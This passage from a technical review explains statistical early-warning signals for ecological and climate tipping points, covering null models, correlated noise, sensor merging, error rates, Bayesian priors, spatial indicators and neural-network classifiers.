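Rejecting one of these nulls means that a process of that kind, with constant properties, rarely produces a trend as strong as the observed one. The lake may have lost stability, but it may also have a form of memory that the null left out, or something other than stability may have changed. Lehnertz describes rejection as necessary but not sufficient for reliable detection, because the alternative to any null includes many different explanations.

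Stormier weather, which raises only variance, can be enough to reject all five nulls. So can more persistent weather, which raises both variance and φ. An AR(2) surrogate allows for persistent noise but keeps that persistence constant, so it doesn't protect against weather that becomes more persistent over time. Bernuzzi, Kuehn and Morr (2025) prove in *Critical Slowing Down in Bifurcating Stochastic Partial Differential Equations with Red Noise* that this problem also occurs in spatially extended systems, where changing noise correlations can mask a real warning as well as produce a false one.

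Correlated noise also makes it harder to identify a bifurcation from the shape of an indicator's rise. *Warning signs for non-Markovian bifurcations* (2021) proves that, depending on the noise, the expected power law can have a different exponent or disappear. Non-normal systems can produce false alarms, and *Illusions of Criticality* (2024) derives that their memory lengthens with the square of their tendency to amplify disturbances.

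Analysts can estimate the recovery rate from the variance or from φ, but agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators* (2025) shows that the estimates are mathematically linked in any record without gaps, whatever process produced the data. How closely they agree depends largely on the first data point.

A more demanding null model would include the suspected alternative explanation for the trend. If there are weather records for the lake, the analyst can measure how the weather's persistence changed and simulate a lake with a constant recovery rate under that weather. An observed trend that still stands out against these simulations would be much better evidence of lost stability. Lehnertz similarly advises building further properties of the data into the null model.

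A short record may not reveal a real decline in stability, so failing to reject a null model is not evidence of stability. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) fits two models to the data, one stable and one losing stability, and simulates from both. If the two sets of simulations give similar results, the record can't show whether the system is losing stability. Repeating such comparisons across many systems yields error rates, which a single p-value does not.

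### Merged instruments and filled gaps

Long satellite records usually combine data from several instruments. The agencies and researchers who merge the data carefully match averages and long-term trends, but pay less attention to variance and autocorrelation. *Reliability of resilience estimation based on multi-instrument time series* (Smith, Zotta and colleagues, 2023) examines how this affects the indicators.

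Measurement error that is independent from one reading to the next adds to the variance and pulls φ toward zero. Suppose the vegetation fluctuates with a variance of 1 and a φ of 0.5, and a single satellite adds error with a variance of 1. The record then has a variance of 2 and a φ of 0.25. Averaging readings from four such satellites cuts the error variance to 0.25, so the record has a variance of 1.25 and a φ of 0.40. An analyst who looked only at φ would conclude that the vegetation had become less stable, even though only the number of satellites had changed.

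Smith and colleagues simulated vegetation with constant stability and observed it with a changing mix of five sensors, modelled on an archive of microwave measurements from 1987 to 2017. They repeated this 1,000 times. They computed φ and variance for each simulated location, and the medians across locations moved in opposite directions. The global medians from the real archive did too, following paths quite similar to the simulated ones. At least part of the apparent global change in resilience could therefore come from the changing mix of sensors.

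Averaging the indicators across locations worsens the problem caused by a change of sensors, because chance fluctuations at different locations cancel out but the effect of the change, which all locations share, does not. Smith and colleagues found less bias when they averaged the measurements first and then computed the indicators, since much of the measurement error cancels in the average. They recommend this only for regions that behave as a unit.

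At most individual locations in the real data, φ and variance rose and fell together, including in a record from a single type of instrument. Smith and colleagues infer that trends at single locations are reliable, although they can't rule out some remaining influence from the sensors. The shared movement is evidence against changing measurement error as the main cause, but more persistent weather would also move the two indicators together. Smith and colleagues see no safe way to correct the merged records worldwide, because subtracting the global average could remove real changes in resilience along with the artefact. They prefer single-sensor records where these exist.

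Filling gaps in a record has a similar effect on φ. Suppose the true values are independent, every second one is missing, and the analyst replaces each missing value with the average of its two neighbours. Each filled value then resembles its neighbours, so the measured φ rises from zero to about 0.67, while the average variance falls by a quarter. If the gaps become more frequent over time, φ rises with them. If the early part of the record has the most gaps, as is common when monitoring improves, φ starts too high, which can hide a real increase. Surrogates made from the filled record don't correct for this, because they spread the effect of the filling evenly over the whole series.

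The gaps can also be left unfilled. *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems* (Smith, Morr and colleagues, 2026) estimates stability with a regression that tolerates gaps and irregular sampling, needs little data preparation, and can account for measurement uncertainty that varies over time.

### Separating the system from its noise

When the noise is persistent, φ mixes two kinds of memory. Write r for the fraction of a disturbance that survives from one measurement to the next, which is exp(−αΔt), and ρ for the correlation between successive kicks. With independent kicks, φ equals r. Boettner and Boers (2022), in *Critical slowing down in dynamical systems driven by nonstationary correlated noise*, start from the general result

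φ = (r + ρ)/(1 + rρ)

With r fixed at 0.5, a rise in ρ from 0 to 0.6 lifts φ from 0.50 to 0.85.

To test how this affects a standard analysis, Boettner and Boers simulated a stable linear system 500 times, with ρ rising from 0 to 0.6 in each run, and compared each indicator's trend with its trends in 1,000 phase-randomised surrogates. Variance and φ gave false alarms in nearly 100% of the runs. The same test gave false alarms at about the intended rate when the noise was independent, so the surrogates worked as designed. Longer records made false alarms more frequent because the change in the noise became clearer.

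Their correction uses a second statistic. After fitting an AR(1) model with coefficient φ to the record, the analyst computes the correlation between successive residuals, the parts of the data that the model fails to predict. In a long record, this correlation approaches rρφ. Adding it to φ gives r + ρ, and dividing it by φ gives rρ. Together, the sum and product determine the two unknown values. For example, if φ is 0.696 and the residual correlation is 0.104, the sum is 0.80 and the product is 0.15, so the values are 0.5 and 0.3.

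A lake with r = 0.5 under noise with ρ = 0.3 produces the same statistics as a lake with r = 0.3 under noise with ρ = 0.5, so the analyst can't tell from the statistics alone which value belongs to the lake. Boettner and Boers give one formula for each case, and the analyst has to decide from other knowledge whether the system or its noise has the longer memory. The correction works well when this is clear. In stable simulations, it brought false alarms back to the intended rate, and it still detected slowing before simulated transitions. When the noise was independent, it missed slightly more transitions than the usual indicators did. It probably also needs more data, which limits its use on sparse records of past climates.

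The correction also assumes that the noise is red, meaning that its memory fades exponentially. *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise* (2023) introduces two more indicators designed to work with either red or independent noise.

### Models in which φ changes

Another approach does away with windows. Myrvoll-Nilsen, Hallali and Rypdal (2025), in *Bayesian analysis of early warning signals using a time-dependent model*, fit a single AR(1) model to the whole record and let its φ change along a straight line:

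φ(t) = a + bt

Time t runs from 0 at the start of the record to 1 at the end, so b is the total change in φ. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution expressing what the analyst believes before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. Here, under the prior, every value of b between −1 and 1 is equally likely. Myrvoll-Nilsen and colleagues report an early-warning signal if the posterior probability that b is positive reaches 0.95. The model also allows for uneven gaps between observations, which makes it suitable for ice cores.

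This removes the overlap problem and directly quantifies uncertainty about the trend, but that uncertainty is conditional on the model. A straight line poorly describes the approach to a fold, where much of the rise in φ comes late, although b would still tend to be positive. More seriously, the model assumes independent kicks, so noise that becomes more persistent would also make b positive. A posterior probability of 0.99 that b is positive would then be strong evidence of a rise in φ, but it would not be evidence about α.

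Whether a warning signal is significant can depend on the assumed noise. Myrvoll-Nilsen and colleagues applied their 2025 model, which uses an AR(1) process, to Greenland ice-core data from before 17 abrupt warmings and found significant signals for several of them. *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series* (2026) replaced the AR(1) process with noise whose memory fades much more slowly, and let the variance change separately from the autocorrelation. It found no significant signals before the warmings, and neither did a new analysis with a modified version of the 2025 model.

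## Measuring detection and false-alarm rates

To measure how well a warning method works, researchers have to apply it both to systems that tipped and to systems under similar pressure that did not. If they tested only systems that tipped, a method that always gave a warning would have a perfect detection rate, and its false alarms would go unmeasured. The pressures should be similar because a method tested on, for example, lakes under very different pressures might only be distinguishing polluted lakes from clean ones.

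A prediction that a system will tip can't be proved wrong unless it has a deadline. Ashwin and colleagues therefore predict whether a system will start to tip within a fixed period, called the horizon. They also decide in advance what counts as tipping, typically a rate of change above a chosen value. With a horizon of ten years, a lake that starts to tip in year eleven counts as not tipping, so a method's error rates depend on the horizon.

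### From alarms to error rates

Suppose an analyst has records from 200 lakes, of which 100 tipped within ten years of the last measurement. The analyst computes Kendall's τ for the variance of each lake and raises an alarm if τ exceeds a threshold. If 80 of the 100 lakes that tipped set off the alarm, the true-positive rate, or sensitivity, is 80%. If 20 of the other 100 lakes set it off, the false-positive rate is 20%. Specificity is the share of non-tipping lakes that get no alarm, here 80%.

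Lowering the threshold detects more of the lakes that tip but also causes more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It runs from a threshold so high that no lake sets off the alarm to one so low that every lake does. For a method that guesses at random, the curve is a straight diagonal line.

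The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lake that tipped scores higher than a randomly chosen lake that did not, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Two methods with the same AUC can still perform very differently at the low false-positive rates a lake manager might require.

Informedness measures performance at a single threshold. It is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or 0.6 in the lake example. A value of 0 means the predictions are no better than chance, and −1 means every prediction is wrong.

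### Estimating error rates from one record

Few researchers have 200 comparable lakes. The two-model comparison in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, by the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings, estimates error rates from a single record instead. One model is stable, and the other moves towards a fold at a steady speed. For each model, the analyst finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. That highest probability is the model's maximum likelihood, written L₀ for the stable model and L₁ for the declining one. The test statistic is the deviance:

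δ = 2(log L₁ − log L₀)

The stable model is the declining model with the speed of decline set to zero, so the declining model always fits at least as well and δ is never negative. To find out how large δ must be to count as evidence, Boettiger and Hastings simulated 500 records from each fitted model, then fitted both models to every simulated record. This gave 500 values of δ for a stable system and 500 for a declining one. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for each threshold on δ gives an ROC curve.

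Boettiger and Hastings tried this on three records: a simulated population under a steadily rising death rate, water fleas in a laboratory tank that experimenters were driving towards collapse, and deuterium measurements, which track past temperature, from an Antarctic ice core. They picked the water flea record because its variance rose. The deviances for the three records were 5.1, 6.0 and 83.9, in that order. The Akaike information criterion, a common rule for choosing between models, would have favoured declining stability in all three cases, but it gives no error rates. The table compares the likelihood method with the usual test, which looks for a rising trend in variance.

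| Record | Observations | Declines detected at 5% false alarms: variance | Declines detected at 5% false alarms: likelihood | False alarms at 90% detection: variance | False alarms at 90% detection: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, the variance trend did about as well as guessing. Autocorrelation did little better, and one stable simulation had an autocorrelation trend with a τ of 0.7 by chance. The likelihood method usually did better, partly because it also uses the size of each change and the expected shift in the average. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it still missed two-thirds of the declines in the water-flea simulations. For the simulated population, the variance trend produced slightly fewer false alarms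 than the likelihood method when both were set to detect 90% of declines.

These rates are a best case, as Boettiger and Hastings acknowledge, because every simulated system followed one of the two models. The perfect score for the ice core means that 121 observations are enough to tell those two models apart, but it doesn't prove that the climate was approaching a fold, because some third process could have produced the record. Boettiger and Hastings also interpolated the ice-core data to get even spacing, which they say adds artificial autocorrelation. The simulated decline is as steep as the one estimated from the record, so if an analyst picks a record because its variance happened to rise, the decline will tend to be too steep and the detection rate too high.

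### Systems chosen because they collapsed

In 1968 the California Supreme Court reversed a conviction that had relied on a mathematics instructor's testimony. He had calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The lower court had treated this as the chance that the defendant was innocent. But in a city of millions, several innocent people might match, and the police had searched for someone who did. Confusing these two probabilities is called the prosecutor's fallacy.

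Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that tests on historical transitions can go wrong in a similar way. A stable system can, rarely, tip by chance. Researchers who search the historical record for abrupt changes will find such cases because they tipped, and may mistake them for systems that were losing stability.

To see how this affects the indicators, they simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. They kept every parameter constant, so no run was approaching a bifurcation. The paper describes 20,000 runs, of which 266 collapsed. (One sentence gives the total as 1,000, but the paper also reports that 1% of runs collapse, which fits 20,000.) For each collapse, they took a stretch of data ending just before the population crossed the critical size, and computed variance and autocorrelation in windows half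 as long as the stretch.

In the runs that collapsed, τ tended more towards positive values for both indicators than in a random sample of all runs. Many collapses therefore seemed to come with a warning, although stability had never changed. The same bias appeared in a second model, where the population has two stable sizes above zero. The likelihood method detected no significant movement towards a fold in any of the 266 runs, but Boettiger and Hastings caution that the bias may affect it too.

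The further a stable population moves from its usual size, the more strongly it tends to return, so it can only reach the critical size through a rapid series of losses. During that series, each value is close to the previous one and far from the average. This raises both autocorrelation and variance at the end of the record, which causes the false warnings.

Boettiger and Hastings argue that the collapse of these populations does not make the warnings correct, because at the time of the forecast each population was still more likely to recover than to collapse. Researchers can't easily remove the bias by cutting off the final excursion, because they don't know exactly where the stable state was. In a system that really was approaching a fold, an earlier cut would also discard the part of the record with the strongest signal. Replicated experiments avoid the bias because researchers can analyse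 every population they started with, whether or not it collapsed.

Drake responded in 2013 that the bias might allow forecasts of transitions caused purely by chance, which researchers had thought impossible. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, called this interpretation too generous. They reran the population model along with a linear system that has only one stable state and so cannot tip. This time they selected runs that had strayed unusually far from the stable state, whether or not a transition followed. In the linear system, the cut-off was about 3.6 standard deviations from the average. The trends again shifted towards positive values in both models, so large excursions in general produce the pattern.

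They also used a result from probability theory to show that any such warning would be brief. The wait for an excursion grows exponentially with the square of its size, but the time the excursion itself takes grows only with the logarithm of its size.

The reply shows that the pattern can't be used to tell whether a system can tip. It leaves open whether the pattern is useful in a system known to have a second state, where a population far below its usual size is closer to the tipping point. To find out, someone would have to count how many of the alarms across all the runs were followed by a collapse within a set time.

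### What an alarm means when tipping is rare

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate describe how often alarms occur in systems whose outcome is known. A lake manager has the reverse problem of judging how likely a lake is to tip after an alarm. That probability depends on both rates and on the prior, which is how likely tipping was judged to be before anyone looked at the indicator.

Suppose 5% of lakes under a certain pressure tip within ten years, and a method has 80% sensitivity and a 20% false-positive rate. Out of 1,000 lakes, 50 will tip, and 40 of those will set off the alarm. Of the 950 that won't tip, 190 will also set it off. That makes 230 alarms, of which 40 are correct, so a lake with an alarm has about a 17% chance of tipping. The table repeats the calculation for other priors.

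| Chance of tipping before the test | Chance after an alarm | Chance after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |

The method is the same in every row. Its ROC curve doesn't depend on how common tipping is, because the true-positive rate is calculated only from tipping cases and the false-positive rate only from non-tipping cases. The proportions of the two affect only how precisely an analyst can estimate AUC, although Du Plessis and colleagues write that AUC itself is sensitive to them. Their practical warning still holds, because a method with a high AUC can produce mostly false alarms when tipping is rare. If the prior probability of tipping is 5%, this method would need to cut its false-positive rate from 20% to about 4%, without losing sensitivity, for an alarm to mean a 50% chance of tipping.

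The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where tipping counts as 1 and not tipping as 0, so lower is better. Someone who ignores the indicator and forecasts 5% for every lake scores 0.0475. Someone who forecasts 17% after an alarm and 1.3% otherwise scores 0.043, only slightly better. Someone who forecasts 100% after an alarm and 0% otherwise scores 0.20, far worse than ignoring the indicator.

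Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, compare a warning signal to a car alarm. A burglary will probably set off the alarm, but most alarms have other causes, such as passing trucks. They propose that researchers report the probability of tipping using Bayes' theorem:

odds of tipping after the signal = likelihood ratio × odds of tipping before it

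The likelihood ratio is the probability of the signal if a tipping point is approaching, divided by its probability if none is. In the lake example it is 80/20, or 4. The denominator is the difficult part. Most studies consider only random fluctuation as an alternative, but Rietkerk and colleagues want the denominator to cover every plausible cause, including smooth transitions, changes in measurement and outside shocks. In a climate simulation that included a huge volcanic eruption in 1257, they found significant rises in autocorrelation over 20% of the Earth's surface and in variance over 24%. Because neighbouring places fluctuate together, rises over areas this large could still arise by chance, so they were not significant for the planet as a whole.

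Rietkerk and colleagues illustrated the calculation with a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. The model tips at a fold if a feedback is strong and changes smoothly if it is weak. They simulated each version 1,000 times, then supposed that observations gave a τ of 0.3 for autocorrelation, which was significant at the 5% level against surrogates. That value was about five times as likely in the smooth version as in the tipping version, a likelihood ratio of 0.191, so the statistically significant signal would be evidence against tipping. If experts had judged tipping half as likely as no tipping, the odds of tipping would fall from 0.5 to 0.0955, and the probability from 33% to 8.7%. Rietkerk and colleagues chose the value of 0.3 arbitrarily and drew no conclusion about the real Atlantic.

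### Where a prior can come from

A system that has never tipped provides no events from which to estimate how often it tips, and even a long record without tipping leaves the risk uncertain. For example, a lake with a 3% chance of tipping each year would have about a 5% chance of lasting 100 years without tipping, but a 46% chance of tipping within the next 20. A 100-year record without tipping is therefore compatible with a 20-year risk anywhere from almost zero to nearly even odds. This range does not account for rising pressure on the lake.

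Rietkerk and colleagues suggest drawing on computer models, evidence from past climates, similar systems elsewhere and expert judgement, each of which has problems. Simple climate models tip readily, but in a systematic search of complex ones, each abrupt shift appeared in only a minority of models, mostly under the highest emissions. The complex models may include stabilising processes that the simple ones lack, or they may be too stable. Past climates can provide examples of real transitions, but researchers who ignore the periods when similar pressure caused none will repeat the prosecutor's fallacy. Experts may already have read about the warning signals, so using their judgement as a prior could count the same evidence twice.

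Reporting the likelihood ratio separately, with results for several priors, lets readers see how much the conclusion depends on the prior. With a ratio of 4, someone who starts with a 1% probability of tipping ends at 4%, and someone who starts at 20% ends at 50%. They still disagree, but they can see that the disagreement comes from their priors. This works only if the likelihood ratio is sound. Rietkerk and colleagues note that leaving out plausible alternative explanations makes the probability of tipping too high.

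### Turning a trend into a dated forecast

Ashwin and colleagues test forecasts that extrapolate α², the squared recovery rate, which is expected to fall linearly near a fold. In the earlier example, α² was falling by 0.018 a year and had reached 0.64. Extending the line gives 0.28 after another 20 years and −0.08 after 40. If the alarm threshold is zero, the method predicts tipping within 40 years but not within 20. A forecaster more worried about misses can raise the threshold to 0.3, which would also trigger the 20-year alarm.

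They tested this method's skill on 1,000 simulations of their model with a fold at a forcing of 2. In each run, the forcing rose towards either 1 or 3, chosen at random. For each prediction time and horizon, they compared 100 runs that tipped before the deadline with 100 that did not. The method worked well with short horizons when the system was already close to the fold. Its skill dropped quickly with longer horizons or earlier predictions, even though every run met the method's assumptions of a fold and weak noise. Early on, the forcing has barely changed in either group, so the records look similar.

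Forcing that changes direction makes prediction harder. When the forcing rose to a peak of 1.5 or 2.5 and then fell back, skill was substantially lower, even at the best combinations of timing and horizon. For a faster system that was affected by its driver only while the driver was tipping, the forecast was no better than chance until the driver began to tip. These error rates apply to a real system only if the simulations include the kinds of forcing and noise that will act on it.

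### Choosing when to raise the alarm

A common rule selects the threshold whose point on the ROC curve is closest to the top left corner, where sensitivity is 100% and there are no false alarms. This rule doesn't account for how rare tipping is or how harmful each type of error is. For example, the lake manager could use a stricter threshold with a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Among 1,000 lakes with a 5% prior probability of collapse, the original threshold detects 15 more collapses than the stricter one but causes about 142 more false alarms. The rule still selects the original threshold, which is better only if detecting one more collapse is worth at least 9.5 more false alarms.

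Du Plessis and colleagues point out that a manager need not wait for a warning before taking an action that costs nothing. If the action has a cost, the manager should act when the probability of tipping exceeds that cost divided by the loss the action would prevent. With a 17% chance of tipping, an action that costs a tenth of the prevented loss is worthwhile, while one that costs a third is not. Rietkerk and colleagues accept that a low probability may justify an alarm when the consequences are severe, but they worry that the public may become less willing to listen to the case for cutting emissions if tipping points don't arrive when predicted.

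The manager also needs enough time to respond. Du Plessis and colleagues separate the time needed to reach a decision from the time needed to carry it out. If a town needs two years to agree on a sewage plant and five to build it, an alarm three years before a lake tips comes too late for the plant to prevent the change. With a ten-year horizon, the usual scoring would still count that alarm as a success. A fairer test would count only alarms that arrive at least seven years ahead, which would lower the measured sensitivity. Preparing for a collapse may take less time than preventing it, so an alarm that comes too late for prevention can still help people prepare.

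People also respond when no alarm sounds. Diekert, Heyen and colleagues, in *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* (2025), model a manager who doesn't know where the tipping point is. In the University of Augsburg's explanation of the model, fishery managers choose how much to catch, and a scientific agency monitors the fish and calculates an indicator that rises as the tipping point gets closer. If the indicator passes a trigger value, the agency warns the managers, who can adjust the next catch.

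When no warning comes, managers have reason to believe the tipping point is further away, and they may decide to catch more fish. Diekert and colleagues find that a warning system can therefore improve knowledge of where the tipping point lies while increasing the risk of crossing it. A lower trigger value would miss fewer dangerous situations, so the absence of a warning would be more reassuring, but it would also cause more false alarms. Error rates measured on fisheries without a warning system may not hold once managers rely on one, because their catches then depend on whether the alarm has sounded.

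## Tests on simulated systems and classifiers trained on them

Researchers can simulate a system with a known tipping point thousands of times, with and without rising pressure, and count the detections and false alarms. But they have to choose the feedbacks, the noise and how fast the pressure rises.

### Benchmarks on simulated ecosystems

Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, compared a wide range of indicators on the same two simulated records. Both records came from a model of a resource, such as pasture, that collapses at a fold when grazing becomes too heavy.

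The first record was close to ideal because the noise was weak and grazing rose steadily over 1,000 time steps. The pasture collapsed at about step 970. Autocorrelation rose almost in a straight line, with a Kendall's τ of 0.94 and a p-value of at most 0.001. Other indicators performed worse, even on this record. The standard deviation rose with a p-value of 0.073, and skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, changed in the expected direction with a p-value of 0.8. Dakos and colleagues also fitted autoregressive models whose coefficients could change over time. The estimated slowdown had a τ of 0.74 when the model used one previous value to predict the next, but only 0.16 when it used three.

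In the second record, the noise was five times as strong and grazing rose over 10,000 steps. The pasture flickered, jumping back and forth between its two states long before it settled in the overgrazed one. The standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 and then fell, because by then the pasture spent most of its time overgrazed. Someone who began monitoring then would have seen the indicator fall.

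Dakos and colleagues found no single best indicator and recommended combining several. Their comparison gives no error rates because it used only two runs, one of each kind, and both ended in collapse. They suggested repeating the test on many runs.

Field records are usually noisier and much shorter. In the same year, Perretti and Munch published a harsher test, *Regime shift indicators fail under noise levels commonly observed in ecological systems*. To address that poor performance, Heßler and Kamps (2022), in *Quantifying resilience and the risk of regime shifts under strong correlated noise*, propose estimating the slope of the system's feedbacks at the stable state directly, instead of inferring it from variance or autocorrelation. In earlier simulations by Contamin and Ellison (2009), the indicators' power, the chance of detecting a real approach to a threshold, also fell quickly as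 variability within and between years increased.

A rise in φ is much harder to detect in a short record. In the earlier example of a fold, φ rises from 0.37 to 0.73 by the time the system has covered nine-tenths of the distance to the fold. If an analyst estimates each value from a separate window of 485 observations, as the first pasture record would allow, a rough calculation puts the rise at about seven times its standard error, so a test would almost always detect it. Thirty years of annual counts allow only 15 observations per window. The rise is then about 1.2 times its standard error, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect it only about a third of the time.

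### Transitions without a warning

Some transitions would be missed even with more data, because nothing slows down beforehand or because the slowing occurs in a quantity that nobody measures, such as the number of juvenile prey in the predator-prey model of Boerlijst and colleagues.

Critical slowing down requires a stable state to which the system returns. A chaotic system never settles, because its own dynamics keep it fluctuating even without noise. The logistic map, a textbook model of a population x from one generation to the next, is a simple example:

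next x = r x(1 − x)

The parameter r sets the growth rate. If x exceeds 1, the formula gives a negative number for the next generation, which means extinction. The largest value the formula can produce is r/4, so the population is safe until r reaches 4. Just above 4, x will almost certainly exceed 1 eventually, and the population will die out. At the threshold, the variance is 0.125 and the correlation between successive generations, φ, is exactly zero, so an analyst waiting for φ to approach 1 would get no warning.

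Hastings and Wysham (2010), in *Regime shifts in ecological systems can occur with no warning*, examined several ecological models under slowly changing conditions. They argued that many ecological systems do not behave like a marble in a smooth valley, and so will not show the usual indicators before a shift.

Fast forcing can cause a system to tip while its recovery rate stays the same. Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, describe this as a failure to keep up with a moving stable state. Suppose that a fraction r of the gap between the system and its stable state survives each time step, while the stable state moves by a distance d. The gap then settles at

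d/(1 − r)

If r is 0.8 and d is 0.1, the system trails its stable state by 0.5. If the stable state moves twice as fast, the gap doubles to 1.0. If the edge of the basin is 0.7 from the stable state, the system tips only under the faster change, although r is 0.8 in both cases.

Under fast forcing, the usual indicators, variance and autocorrelation, may rise for reasons that have little to do with whether the system tips. Nathaniel and colleagues simulated an oscillating system under such forcing, and both indicators increased in the runs that tipped and in those that did not.

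### A false alarm from melting sea ice

In *False alarms*, Wagner and Eisenman (2015) used an idealised climate model in which sea ice shrinks smoothly as the planet warms. The model has no bifurcation, and the retreat does not speed up as the last ice disappears. Yet the autocorrelation of the summer ice area rose, while its variance fell.

The physical cause was a change in heat capacity, the amount of heat needed to warm the surface by one degree. Open water has a much larger effective heat capacity than thin ice, so as water replaces ice, the surface takes longer to recover from a warm or cold spell. A simplified equation shows the effect. Let T be the departure from the normal temperature, C the heat capacity, λ the extra heat that the surface loses for each degree of warming, and s the strength of random heating and cooling. Then

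C dT = −λT dt + s dW

Dividing by C gives a recovery rate of λ/C and a noise strength of s/C, so the variance is s²/(2λC). If the recovery rate starts at 1.0 and the heat capacity doubles while the stabilising feedback λ stays constant, φ rises from 0.37 to 0.61 for measurements one time unit apart, and the variance halves.

Surrogate data would not have prevented this false alarm, because the autocorrelation really rose. Requiring both indicators to rise would have prevented it, but Wagner and Eisenman also describe a similar mechanism that raises both without a bifurcation. A climate scientist can rule out such explanations only by knowing what is physically changing in the system.

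### Snapshots across space

An indicator computed over time needs a long record, and a fast-changing system may be in a very different state by the end of it. A spatial indicator compares many places at the same moment. If the patches of a forest are nearly independent, for example, each one is like a separate run of the same experiment, and the variance across patches should rise as they all lose stability.

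In *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on a model with a fold. They moved the control parameter 90% of the way to the fold in 5,000 runs, held it constant in 5,000 others, and calculated the AUC. The results depended on ε, which is the system's response time divided by the time over which the forcing changes, and on the correlation length, which is the distance over which neighbouring places fluctuate together.

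The temporal indicators had skill only when ε was below about 0.1, meaning that the system responded at least ten times faster than the forcing changed. With a badly chosen window, the limit fell below 0.01. When places were independent, the spatial indicators kept some skill up to an ε of about 1. They lost it when the correlation length approached the size of the system, because all the places moved together and a snapshot contained little more information than a single measurement.

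Clarke and colleagues also roughly estimated ε for six parts of the climate system, assuming that the forcing changes over 50 years. The estimates range from 0.3 to 6 for the Atlantic overturning circulation, 1 to 4 for the Amazon rainforest and 20 to 300 for the Greenland ice sheet. None is below 0.1. If these systems behave like the model, temporal indicators would have little skill for most of them under present-day warming. Spatial indicators might do better for forests, which have short correlation lengths, than for an ocean circulation that moves as a unit. Neither kind of indicator would work for a very slow ice sheet.

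In a further test, Clarke and colleagues moved the system away from the fold, so that any significant rise in an indicator was a false alarm. The spatial indicators gave fewer false alarms than the temporal ones, especially when the system was slow. But conditions were the same everywhere in the model, whereas the parts of real landscapes, food webs and transport networks differ even when no transition is near.

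Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, shows that the expected spatial variance on a network is the sum of two terms:

expected spatial variance = variance of the stable states across nodes + average contribution of fluctuations

Here a node is one part of the network, such as a species or a town. Only the second term can grow without limit near a fold. It does so if noise disturbs the system in the slow direction and that direction does not shift all nodes equally. The first term can rise or fall, depending on the network and on which condition is changing, and it may hide the second term's growth.

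*Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (Bandara, Yu and Masuda, 2026) removes the first term by subtracting from each node its own average from a time when the system was far from tipping. The study simulated four kinds of system on 40 networks, under ten combinations of system and changing condition. When the connections between nodes weakened, the stable states moved closer together, so the ordinary spatial variance fell as the tipping point approached. It showed the accelerating rise expected before tipping in no more than 20% of the networks. With the baseline subtracted, the variance showed that rise in at least 85% of the networks under eight of the ten combinations, and in 60% under the worst.

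All of these runs led to a tipping point, so the percentages are detection rates without matching false-alarm rates. The method also needs measurements from a safe period. A lake that was already heavily polluted when monitoring began, as Lake Veluwe was, may have none.

### Training a classifier on simulated bifurcations

Researchers can simulate as many tipping systems as they need and train a classifier to find warning patterns in the records. These patterns may carry over to real systems because very different systems behave like the same normal form near a given type of bifurcation. A classifier trained on enough simulated fold bifurcations might therefore recognise one in an ecosystem that was not in its training data.

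In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, Bury and colleagues (2021) generated random equations for two interacting variables and selected those with a fold, Hopf or transcritical bifurcation. They then simulated each system with noise while its control parameter moved towards the bifurcation, and ran other simulations in which the parameter stayed fixed. They subtracted a smooth curve from each record, which left a large set of fluctuations with known labels.

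They used these records to train a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers that training tunes until the outputs match the labels. For each new record, the network outputs four probabilities that add up to 1, one for each of the three types of bifurcation and one for no approaching bifurcation. Bury and colleagues tested it on 268 records from models and real systems in ecology, climate science, epidemiology and engineering. They reported that the network had much higher sensitivity and specificity than variance or autocorrelation.

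Du Plessis and colleagues attribute the advantage of such classifiers to higher-order statistics that the usual indicators may not capture. Near a fold, for instance, the feedbacks are weaker on the side facing the unstable state, so excursions in that direction tend to be larger and last longer. A network can learn this asymmetry, which variance and φ do not measure, and this may also help it distinguish bifurcations that look the same in the linear equation.

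The advantage depends on how the analyst prepares the data, as Bury himself warned with Dablander in a 2022 letter. The classifier receives only what is left after the analyst subtracts a trend. If it was trained on records detrended in one way and the analyst uses another method or bandwidth, the new record may contain slow waves that appeared only in tipping systems in the training data. Du Plessis and colleagues cite the letter in warning that classifiers remain prone to false positives, especially for cases outside their training set.

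When forcing is fast, subtracting the trend may discard the most useful information, because the trend includes the gap between the system and its moving stable state. Huang, Bathiany and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for predicting rate-induced tipping*, trained networks on three simple systems in which some noisy runs tip and others do not under the same forcing. The networks gave early warnings in cases where indicators of slowing down generally cannot separate the two. Huang and colleagues also traced the predictions back through the network to find when in a record it began to detect the coming transition.

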